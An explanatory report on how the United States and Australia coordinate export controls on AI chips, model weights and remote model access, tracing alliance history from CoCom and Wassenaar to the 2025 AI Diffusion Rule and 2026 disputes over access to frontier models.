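# How the United States and Australia coordinate controls on AI technology

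## What is being controlled, and where Australia stands

Export controls on artificial intelligence are government rules on who abroad may obtain advanced AI or the means to build and run it. The United States has the most to control because American companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models, and design most of the specialised chips that train and run them. The US government mainly wants to keep that capability from rivals, above all China. Australia, by contrast, has been a treaty ally since 1952, shares intelligence with the United States, and relies on American firms for its most advanced AI.

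A government that wants to keep AI from its rivals must decide how much access to give its allies. Chips and model files may leak to rivals through allies that can buy freely, but restricting allies as tightly as everyone else weakens countries the government expects to fight beside and gives them a reason to find other suppliers. In June 2026, a US directive suspended access to two models from Anthropic, a leading American developer, for all foreign nationals, including Australians. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026) concluded from the episode that Washington has both the legal standing and the political will to give every other country less access than it allows at home.

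### Chips, weights and remote access

Three things can be withheld: the chips, the model's weights, and remote access to a model that someone else is running.

A chip is a physical object that crosses a border once, with a named buyer on the paperwork, and officials can stop it there. Once it is in a foreign data centre, the government that allowed the export has no easy way to get it back, so chip controls focus on vetting the buyer beforehand. That government can still refuse the next shipment, which matters a good deal to a buyer who needs newer chips every few years.

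Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and nobody can recall a copy. Most leading American developers therefore keep their weights private, though some companies publish theirs as "open-weight" models. According to Merchant, Australia can hold weights on its own premises by downloading an open-weight model or by having a closed one physically carried into a classified facility. Either gives some protection against a sudden cut-off, because the copy keeps working.

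This protection weakens over time, however. Open-weight models lag behind the frontier, and their developers may stop releasing them. Each new version of a closed model in a classified facility needs a new permission and transfer, so Merchant calls transferred weights "a depreciating asset". The Lowy Institute's *Why "Australian AIs only" is harder than it sounds* compares AI models to the F-35 fighter. To make full use of the aircraft it owns, Australia needs continual reprogramming and updates, and it set up a laboratory in the United States with Britain to produce the mission data. AI models are replaced much faster than fighters, so even if Australia negotiated perfect access to a frontier model today, a more capable successor could be out within six months.

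With remote access, the customer sends requests over the internet to a model on the provider's machines, and the weights never leave those machines. The provider, or a government with power over it, can cut off access at any moment, for one user or a whole country. Most Australian use of frontier models works this way, including use by the country's cyber defenders. Abigail Bradshaw, who heads the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, told a parliamentary inquiry in September 2026 that her agency had the most advanced models available but that this access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". At the same hearing, reported in Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026), the Defence Department's chief AI officer, Chris Crozier, said Defence could not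 work with offshore technology "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off".

Remote access is the safest way for the United States to share AI technology because it hands over nothing that can leak. This also makes it the least secure way for Australia to receive the technology, since Australia has nothing to keep if access ends.

### The vocabulary of US export law

An export licence is a government's permission to send a given item to a given buyer for a stated use. An exemption, which US civilian regulations call a "licence exception", lets exporters who meet the rule's conditions proceed without applying. The practical difference is large for an ally, because under a licence requirement US officials decide each case while the buyer waits. An exemption is a standing permission, but the government that wrote it can change it.

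US export controls fall under two sets of regulations. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and dual-use items. Advanced AI chips are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. The same processor can train a model to read X-rays or to pick out targets in satellite images. The division matters for Australia because its best-known privilege, licence-free defence trade under the AUKUS partnership, grew out of military cooperation and does not by itself determine who may use a commercial AI model.

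"Export" has a broader meaning in these rules than in ordinary speech. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), it includes any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. It also includes releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. If a company lets an Australian engineer in California read controlled design files, it has made an export to Australia. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* tells its researchers that the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or people with protected status there. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, fundamental research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish is also exempt.

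For a deemed export, the EAR consider only the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. ITAR count every country where the person has ever held either, according to JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade*. If an engineer grew up in China and later became an Australian citizen, showing her controlled civilian technology in California is an export to Australia, but showing her controlled military data is an export to both Australia and China. Australia has many migrants, so engineers with more than one past or present nationality are not rare there.

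These rules work well for chips and reasonably well for technical knowledge, but badly for remote access. A customer in Sydney who queries a model running in Virginia receives an answer but not the model's weights or source code, and the definition of "export" in section 734.13 has no clause about using software that stays in the United States.

### What the alliance texts promise

Australia's claim to better treatment than other customers rests on three arrangements, none of which promises access to commercial technology.

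The oldest in its present form is the ANZUS treaty, which Australia, New Zealand and the United States signed in San Francisco in September 1951. The full text is in the Australian Treaty Series as *Security Treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States of America* (1952). Article III requires the parties to consult when any of them believes that the territorial integrity, political independence or security of one of them is threatened in the Pacific. In Article IV, each party recognises that an armed attack on another in the Pacific would endanger its own safety. Each also undertakes to "act to meet the common danger" in line with its own constitutional procedures, but the article doesn't specify what form that action must take.

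Article II comes closest to addressing technology. In it, the parties agree to maintain and develop their capacity to resist armed attack through "self-help and mutual aid". An Australian minister could fairly cite this in an argument about AI for defence, but the argument would be political, because the article does not specify any kind of aid or address what private companies sell.

Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It grew from UKUSA, an Anglo-American agreement of March 1946 on signals intelligence that was extended to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. The released papers stop at 1956. They include the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955),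 a file containing a revision that American and British officials had informally agreed by October 1956. The revision shows that the partners shared generously, but only on a narrow subject.

The two parties were to exchange the products of their work on foreign communications without restriction, except where they agreed otherwise. They were also to share methods and techniques, though either could withhold these when its "special interests" required, as long as it told the other. The agreement covered only communications intelligence. Neither party could pass intercepted information to anyone who would exploit it commercially without the other's consent, and either could end the agreement at any time by giving notice.

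Australia was not a party to the agreement, which treated Commonwealth countries as neither parties nor outsiders. The American side agreed not to make arrangements with Australian signals agencies except through London or with London's approval. Practice has no doubt moved well beyond those terms in the seventy years since, but the agreement covered intelligence, and nothing in it gives a member the right to buy another member's technology.

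The leaders of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the AUKUS security partnership in September 2021, with nuclear-powered submarines for Australia as its first project (Biden, Morrison and Johnson, 2021, *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Scott Morrison of Australia*). They also promised "deeper information and technology sharing" and named artificial intelligence among the first fields for joint work, alongside cyber capabilities, quantum technologies and undersea systems. The whole passage concerns security and defence capabilities. Its commitments are political. The leaders "resolve" and "commit to a shared ambition", but they create no procedure that Australia could use to enforce those commitments. The submarine programme later got its own binding agreements, but the founding statement did not create one for access to AI.

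### Where Australia's AI comes from

Merchant cites figures showing that the United States and China together released 73 cutting-edge AI models in 2024, while the rest of the world released 13. Those counts are two years old and are weak evidence of quality. American companies built every model at the frontier, with Chinese developers some months behind. The United States and China also host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. Australian agencies will not entrust sensitive work to Chinese systems, so the United States is the only country that can supply AI for the uses that matter most to the government. Bradshaw told the parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI and Anthropic were "several leagues ahead" of their competitors.

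Other wealthy countries, including France, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, have invested billions in domestic AI to create an alternative to American and Chinese models. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, noted in mid-2026 that none had yet produced a model that matched the leading ones from either country.

Australia also relies on rented computing power. Running a trained model to answer requests, called inference, takes large numbers of chips, and most organisations rent them from a cloud provider. Gartner (2026) forecast that Australian organisations would spend more than A$33.6 billion on public cloud services in 2026, 17.9% more than the year before. Spending on rented infrastructure, which includes raw computing power, was forecast to grow fastest, at 24.1%. Three American companies held most of the Australian cloud market in 2023. Microsoft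 and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had about 30% and Google about 20%, according to figures from the Australian competition regulator that PYMNTS reported. Smaller providers had the remaining fifth, compared with about 30% outside Australia. The exact shares will have shifted since then.

New construction is adding to the American share of capacity. In April 2026 Microsoft announced a A$25 billion investment to expand its Australian cloud capacity by more than 140% by the end of 2029, and AWS has committed A$20 billion to data centres in Sydney and Melbourne. techpartner.news' *2026 Cloud Covered Report* (2026) gives both dollar figures and also describes the country's largest data centre deal to date, in which the operator CDC is to develop 555 megawatts for a single US technology company, about 40% of the operating capacity of all Australian data centres at the time.

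The government buys from the same firms. GovAI, the platform that offers AI tools to federal agencies, runs on AWS and Microsoft's Azure. Australia chose AWS alone for its most secret material. In July 2024 Albanese, the prime minister, and Marles, the defence minister, announced a Top Secret cloud costing at least A$2 billion over ten years in *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services*. They called it "sovereign" and also listed closer interoperability with the United States among its benefits. The cloud will serve Defence and the ten agencies named in the Office of National Intelligence's *Australian Government Announces Top Secret Cloud*, and Merchant expects it to be operational in 2027. Microsoft had been the candidate for an earlier high-security project but withdrew in 2022 after about 18 months of negotiation, according to Capital Brief's *The long and winding road*.

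### Australian soil and Australian control

A data centre in Sydney is subject to Australian law, and Australian police can enter it. That is useful, as is keeping sensitive data in the country. But a single answer from an AI model may involve different owners for the building and its power supply, the chips, the cloud software that assigns work to them, and the model itself, and an Australian company may own only the building.

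In the A$7 billion partnership between the Australian operator NEXTDC and OpenAI, for example, Merchant describes the facility as Australian-owned, but the models belong to OpenAI and are served on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure. Australian cloud companies such as AUCloud and Vault Cloud operate at a fraction of the scale of the American firms, none hosts a frontier model, and all import American chips. Replacing AWS with a local provider would therefore replace dependence on an American cloud service with dependence on American chips. A chip cutoff would arguably take effect more slowly, because installed chips keep working after the supplier stops shipping.

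Allens' *Navigating the six key issues affecting data centre investment and operation* sets out two legal requirements that give the Australian government power over these facilities. A foreign buyer needs the Treasurer's approval before taking a direct interest in most data centre and cloud businesses. Federal agencies may place classified data only with providers that the government has certified, and certification includes examining who owns and controls them. These requirements let the government keep out unwelcome owners and protect the data inside, but they do not let it compel an American developer to supply its next model.

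The US government has powers over American cloud providers wherever their computers are. Merchant calls these powers "jurisdictional hooks" and argues that US law might allow the government to order a provider to limit access to computing capacity already installed in Australia. Australia could respond with contract terms and its own jurisdiction over the provider's local operations. Merchant thinks these offer real means of resistance but do not guarantee that Australia would prevail. Using these powers against an ally would also have negative consequences for the US government. A chip shortage could similarly reduce Australia's access without any government order, if providers served their larger American customers first.

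Crozier told the September hearing that Defence wanted "the compute", the application, the data and the decision-making "all based in Australia". The Top Secret cloud will put much of this in Australia, but AWS will operate it, and Australia has no other platform at that classification to use if its relationship with the company deteriorates.

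## How alliances have denied technology to rivals

The United States is the only ally that supplies advanced AI, which is unusual in the history of export controls. For most of the past eighty years, several countries could make what the United States wanted to keep from a rival, so an American refusal to sell achieved little unless the others refused too. If an American company turns down an order that a German or Japanese company can fill, the rival gets its machine slightly later, and the American company loses money it could have spent developing its next machine.

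Allies can agree on a common list of goods to withhold, so that a buyer turned away in one country cannot place the same order in another. They can also share intelligence about diversion, in which goods sold to an innocent-looking customer end up with a forbidden one. Diversion is hard for one country to detect alone. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) cites US officials who say that a Chinese or Russian buyer can set up a shell company within days, while investigators may need years to uncover it. A larger alliance also has more customs services to check shipments, and more governments to put pressure on a member that profits from selling what the rest withhold.

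### The temptation to sell

That pressure matters because each ally has a reason to cheat. Suppose that two allies, A and B, can both make a machine that a rival wants. The rival's orders are worth $12 billion in profit, which the allies split if both sell. If the rival gets the machine from either of them, its armed forces improve, and each ally has to spend an extra $10 billion on defence. The results, in billions of dollars, are:

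| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −10, B: +2 |
| **A sells** | A: +2, B: −10 | A: −4, B: −4 |

Whatever A does, B does better by selling. If A refuses to sell, B makes 2 by selling instead of 0 by refusing. If A sells, B loses 4 by selling instead of 10 by refusing. A faces the same choice, so both sell and each loses 4, although both would have been better off if neither had sold.

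Now suppose A bans the sale by law and wants B to do the same. A could offer B a side payment of 3, perhaps as a subsidy or a defence contract. B then gets 3 for refusing and only 2 for selling, so it refuses, and A loses 3 instead of 10. Or A could threaten a penalty of 3, for example by cutting B's manufacturer off from a component it needs. B would then lose 1 by selling, so it refuses and A pays nothing. But if B sells anyway, A loses 10 plus whatever it loses by punishing an ally.

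The allies may not fear the rival equally. If B is far from the rival and expects to lose only 4, it gains 8 by selling alone, so A has to offer or threaten more than 8 to change its mind. A payment that large would use up nearly everything A gains from B's refusal. A is therefore most tempted to use threats when its ally doesn't share the fear behind the policy, which is also when threats cause the most resentment.

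### CoCom

The United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc, and ran it for more than four decades. CoCom met in Paris. It never had a treaty, because several governments did not want to publicize their trade restrictions. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Spain joined in 1985. Australia became the seventeenth member in April 1989, according to an earlier chapter by Mastanduno.

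The Berlin Wall opened seven months later. The Los Angeles Times' *Technology Monitor Opened to Ex-Soviets* (1992) reported that by June 1992 the committee had agreed to accept Russia and the other Soviet successor states as associate members. The committee disbanded in March 1994, so Australia was a member mainly while the committee was winding down its controls.

CoCom kept separate lists for nuclear items, munitions and dual-use industrial goods. A British minister, Francis Maude, told Parliament that the committee was "not an economic embargo" and that licensing depended on whether an export could contribute significantly to the target's military capability (Hansard 1989). Decisions needed unanimous consent, which reassured small members that nobody could outvote them but also let any member delay a stricter list. The committee had about 14 staff in the 1980s and no power to punish anyone,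 so enforcement relied on each member's own police, courts and customs officers.

A member could ask for an exception to sell a listed item if it could show that the item no longer mattered militarily or that military use was unlikely. During the détente of the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved, exceptions numbered in the thousands each year. The United States also asked for them, and the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. Lind and Mastanduno note that as Washington asked for more exceptions, other members did too, and some ignored the committee altogether.

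The best-known breach followed from that loss of discipline. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled milling machines. A Leningrad shipyard used the technology to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines much harder for NATO to track. In 1987, US analysts worked out what had happened. Toshiba had at first refused to sell, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. As in the example above, if Toshiba had still refused, it would have lost the order without keeping the technology from the Soviet navy. French officials later said that their own sales were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well" anyway.

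Washington also tried threats. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies that used American technology, some of which had contracts for a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, usually a reliable supporter of Washington, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil the contracts.

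It is hard to say whether CoCom worked. A Pentagon official who had run the US control effort estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But the Defense Department used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that theft and purchases had cut the US lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy did more damage than the embargo. Soviet factories obtained a lot of Western equipment but struggled to copy it, improve it or spread its use.

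### Wassenaar

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and has 42 participating states, including Russia and the former CoCom members, among them Australia. China does not participate. The arrangement has no named target country. Participating governments agree on a common control list and exchange information about exports, but each decides for itself whether to approve a sale.

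The Wassenaar Arrangement suited the 1990s, when members worried mostly about countries such as North Korea and Iran, but it is poorly suited to denying technology to China. The most advanced chipmaking machines are on the Wassenaar list, but no member has to withhold them from any particular country. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Russia has obstructed updates to the list and used the information members share to gather intelligence. A government that wants to coordinate against a specific rival now has to negotiate with the other suppliers one at a time, as the United States did over chips.

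### Bringing in the Netherlands and Japan

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. American companies dominate the market for some of that equipment, but not for lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the most advanced chips, and it leads the market for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other essential tools. The Diplomat's *Why US Semiconductor Export Controls Backfire* (2024) faults Washington for acting before its allies had agreed and then spending months trying to persuade them. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile equipment, including DUV machines.

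In 2023, Japan restricted exports of key chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands, which had never let ASML ship EUV machines to China, limited exports of some DUV machines. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress" and that there were "hammers in the background".

Rules that apply US export law to goods made abroad gave Washington leverage. One of them, the de minimis rule, requires a US licence for a foreign-made product if controlled American parts or software make up more than a set share of its value. In October 2023 Washington set that share at zero for some advanced lithography equipment, so that even a trivial controlled American component triggered the licence requirement.

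The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control items made abroad with American technology. For example, a factory in Taiwan that makes a chip for a Chinese AI company may need a licence from Washington to ship it, even if the chip contains no American parts and never passes through the United States. The factory needs a licence if it used specified American technology, software or machinery to make the chip, and if the chip and its destination match those in the rule. The US government can penalise a company that ships without a licence, and can cut it off from the American tools it needs to keep operating. The rule dates from 1959, and it is especially powerful in the chip industry because almost all chips are made with American equipment or design software.

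Washington extended the rule again in December 2024. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* lists the other measures issued that day, including controls on the high-bandwidth memory used in AI systems and the addition of 140 companies to the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. One research firm read the new equipment rules to mean that a single American chip in a foreign plant's machinery could bring the plant's products under US law. No American ally has an equivalent power over products made abroad.

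Even when threats of this kind work, they give foreign companies a reason to remove American components from their products. After Washington put similar restrictions on satellites, US companies' share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005.

Congress is considering the MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, which would give allies 150 days to match US restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to use the foreign direct product rule to impose American controls on their equipment, according to Manufacturing Dive. The bill's supporters also have a commercial motive. The Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* says that US restrictions are stronger than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last".

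The Dutch foreign ministry called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that a US bill to curb ASML's sales could end the company's business in China altogether. US lawmakers hope to attach the bill to the annual defence bill in December, and the Dutch cabinet is preparing in case it passes (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

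### Who pays

China supplied nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026. American officials do not answer to Dutch voters for that loss. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that an allied control regime will not last unless the United States acknowledges these unequal costs and offsets them, which amounts to the side payment in the example. In Japan, some politicians and executives worried in 2023 that following Washington would provoke Beijing and hurt companies that depend on Chinese customers.

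Much more trade is at stake than in CoCom's time. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded 10% of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also punish governments that cooperate with Washington. According to Asia Society, Beijing's licensing of rare earths and other critical minerals has turned export controls into a contest in which both sides have leverage. In the example, a country that refuses to sell may now end up below zero, so the payment or threat needed to stop it from selling has to be bigger.

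Washington has used concessions to keep some foreign companies and their governments cooperating with its controls. The Biden administration gave Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to keep supplying their own factories in China with all but the most advanced restricted equipment. As a result, some restricted equipment still reached China.

Australia had much less to lose because it has no company like ASML. Even so, its trade minister, Don Farrell, was cautious when Washington was looking for partners in early 2023. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *US Tech Export Controls on China* quotes him as preferring "cool and calm" diplomacy, in the hope of avoiding the "more draconian actions" the United States had taken.

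Allies also have to judge whether Washington will keep to its own policy, as CoCom's members did when it asked for exceptions in the 1970s. In August 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, which it had restricted in April, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. A rule of January 2026 moved the more powerful H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for eligible Chinese buyers, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and says that the changes disrupt planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. The Dutch can reasonably complain that Congress may order them to stop servicing machines that China already owns, while the US government licenses new American chips for sale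 there.

### Whether the chip controls slowed China

The clearest evidence of an effect is in manufacturing. Without EUV machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, used DUV machines to make 7-nanometre and then 5-nanometre chips, while TSMC was already producing 3-nanometre chips. SMIC also got far fewer usable chips from each batch. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank that is critical of broad chip bans, thinks allied controls on equipment slow China much more effectively than restrictions on the chips themselves (ITIF 2025). It is easier to control a few large machines from a few suppliers than to track small chips.

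Chinese AI developers also paid more. One expert quoted by Lind and Mastanduno estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version designed to comply with the 2022 rules, to do what an American company could do with 1,000 H100s. This rough estimate of the extra hardware needed does not cover how much longer the work would take.

Lind and Mastanduno nevertheless think the controls are failing and may even be speeding up China's progress. They point to reports of $1 billion in smuggled Nvidia chips, and to Huawei's 2023 phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip. Their most striking example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that rivalled leading American systems while using fewer and weaker chips. They argue that the shortage of chips forced Chinese engineers to write more efficient software, and that China, unlike the Soviet Union,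 has an economy that can absorb and improve the technology it obtains.

DeepSeek trained its model on H800s, American chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until Washington tightened the limits in October 2023. The company's success shows that the first version of the rules had a large loophole, but it is weaker evidence of what tighter rules would have done.

The most recent quantitative study of how Chinese developers responded is *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). It tracked "forks" on the code-sharing site GitHub, which are copies of a project that developers make to use or change it. Around major US policy events, weekly forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project, compared with 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The Chinese increase was about twelve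 times as large, but it amounted to only one extra fork per project every seven weeks. The gap was widest around export controls that directly limited access to computing power. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently.

Jin and colleagues present these findings as associations, and other things were happening in Chinese AI at the same time. Their study also measures where developers put their effort, not how capable their models became. It supports the claim that the controls pushed Chinese developers towards open and efficient AI, but it doesn't establish that China is further ahead than it would have been with unlimited American chips.

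Chinese buyers' behaviour suggests that the chip controls hurt them. They ordered more than $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024 and paid smugglers for others, which would make little sense if scarcity were helping them. The controls have probably made Chinese AI more expensive and somewhat slower to develop. Chinese developers are still no more than some months behind the frontier, though nobody can observe how small that gap would be without the controls.

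### Why frontier models are different

Unlike in the example, the most capable AI models have no second supplier. No ally makes a model that a rival could buy instead, so an American refusal is enough to deny the rival allied technology. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how US export law has gradually moved towards models. The law covered chips from October 2022, and a January 2025 rule that also sorted countries into tiers added the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration rescinded that rule before its main obligations took effect. The Commerce Department did not need the Netherlands, Japan or Australia to change their regulations when it ordered Anthropic to block foreign users from two models in June 2026.

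Allies also have less to trade. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) identifies a few places with something the United States needs: the Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and the Gulf states have capital and energy. Even their leverage is limited, because the more the United States depends on a foreign supplier, the harder it will try to build a replacement at home. The article puts Australia among the close allies that will negotiate for better models, shorter delays and firmer guarantees against being cut off, but lists no Australian chokepoint. The closest Australia has is critical minerals, the basis of its role in Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain grouping.

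Washington still needs some help from allies if it wants to share its best models with them. A rival can use an account in an allied country to query a restricted model and train its own system on the answers, which is called distillation, or try to steal weights from an allied data centre. Chicago Policy Review proposes that allies with the best access should accept common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, and control who uses the models and where they are transferred. Australia can do all of this, but these safeguards are a condition for receiving the technology, and the United States can avoid the risk altogether by not sharing. By contrast, when Washington wanted Dutch help with lithography controls, it could not solve its problem by excluding the Netherlands.

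Chinese open-weight models limit what the United States and its allies can deny, because China itself supplies AI models, even to countries that the United States has turned away. An American refusal therefore withholds only the difference in capability between the best American model and the best one already available. That difference can matter a great deal while it lasts, for instance if only the American model can find a serious flaw in widely used software. Once a Chinese developer publishes an equally good model, withholding the American one denies China nothing, regardless of what the allies agree.

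*Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that chip controls cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained, but may slow the training of its next models. Those controls depend on chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan, so the United States still needs both countries to preserve its lead in AI. It does not need Australia in the same way, because Australia makes neither the machines nor the models.

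## How Washington has ranked countries for AI chips

Australia had little to bargain with, but the United States put it in the top group when it first ranked every country for access to AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the ranking in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but the Trump administration abandoned it on 13 May.

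Earlier chip controls had applied to a limited list of destinations. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but exempted the buyers Washington trusted most. One reason for the wider controls was smuggling through intermediaries. Another, according to the United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), was a fear that leading AI companies would build their largest data centres in countries US officials considered less secure, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

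### Three groups of countries

The top group consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they met the rule's security and storage requirements. The existing restrictions continued to apply to the bottom group, which consisted of Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Every other country was in the middle group, including India, Singapore, Portugal and Austria.

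BIS capped the computing power each middle-group country could import, measured in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Each country could receive up to 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, which the law firm Perkins Coie converts to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double its country's cap by making certain commitments to Washington.

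The cap rose in quarterly steps (Arnold & Porter 2025). BIS would review applications with a presumption of approval until a country reached its cap, and would normally refuse them after that. The cap was the same for every country in the group, whatever its size. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* pointed out that India and the Solomon Islands had identical allocations and predicted a "compliance nightmare" for everyone, including BIS.

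Small orders did not need a licence. A buyer outside the embargoed group could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s, according to the government notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*. The buyer could not get these chips through a distributor.

### Trusted data-centre operators

Large cloud companies could avoid the country caps by becoming "validated end users", which meant that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) vetted the company once instead of reviewing each shipment. The chips' owner had to apply. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the applicant had to satisfy BIS about its ownership, staff, suppliers and cybersecurity, and meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud systems.

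Universal status was open only to companies with headquarters in the top group, so an Australian operator could have applied. It let a company build data centres in many countries under one authorisation, but limited where the chips went. The main limits, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, were that the company had to keep at least 75% of its advanced computing power in top-group countries and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with 100,000 identical chips could therefore place 25,000 in the middle group, but no more than 7,000 in one country. To use its full allowance, it would have needed sites in at least four countries.

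National status covered one country and was open to companies from anywhere outside the embargoed group. Each validated company could buy up to about 320,000 high-end chips through 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. That was more than six times the cap for the whole country, and these chips did not count towards the cap. Countries in the middle group could therefore have had very large data centres if BIS had approved the companies running them.

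### The same order in Sydney and Kuala Lumpur

If an Australian company in Sydney and a Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur had each ordered 10,000 H100s under the rule, each order would have totaled about 158 million TPP.

The Sydney company would have certified that it met the conditions of the exemption, and the seller could then have shipped the chips without applying to Washington. Australia had no national cap. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) explains that the exemption depended on where the buyer was headquartered as well as where it was located. A Sydney subsidiary of a Singaporean firm could not have used it.

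The Malaysian order was almost six times the small-order limit, so the seller would have had to apply for a licence and attach a purchase order or similar contract to prove that the sale was real. If BIS had approved it, the order would have used a fifth of Malaysia's three-year allocation. BIS could have refused if other Malaysian buyers had already taken what was available that quarter. The buyer could instead have applied for national status, which meant opening its ownership and security to American inspection, or rented computing power from an American company with universal status instead of buying the chips.

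### Closed model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule was also the first US regulation to control model weights. It covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations, a threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule exempted weights that a developer had published for anyone to download.

BIS also used this control to limit what Chinese companies could do with rented chips. It had long held that renting out computing power was not an export. But if a Chinese company trained a powerful model in a foreign data centre, the weights would eventually go to China, which was an export. The rule therefore presumed that some cloud services for Chinese AI developers would lead to an illegal export of weights. When the administration abandoned the rule, it appeared to reopen the rental loophole, according to the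 National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*.

### Why the rule failed

The middle group included NATO members such as Portugal. It also included Austria, which belongs to the European Union but not to NATO. Both faced the same cap as countries with no security ties to Washington. Germany and the Netherlands, their partners in the EU's single market, did not face that cap.

Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle argued that the rule would cost American companies sales even in friendly countries without stopping China. Ned Finkle, an Nvidia vice-president, said the rule "threatens to squander America's hard-won technological advantage". Nvidia had an interest in selling more chips, but it was reasonable to worry that quotas would push middle-group countries towards Chinese suppliers.

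Enforcement was another weak point. BIS took an average of 38 days to process a licence application in 2023, and its staff had barely grown in recent years, according to the United States Studies Centre. A worldwide licence requirement would have given it many more applications to process and quotas to track for well over a hundred countries.

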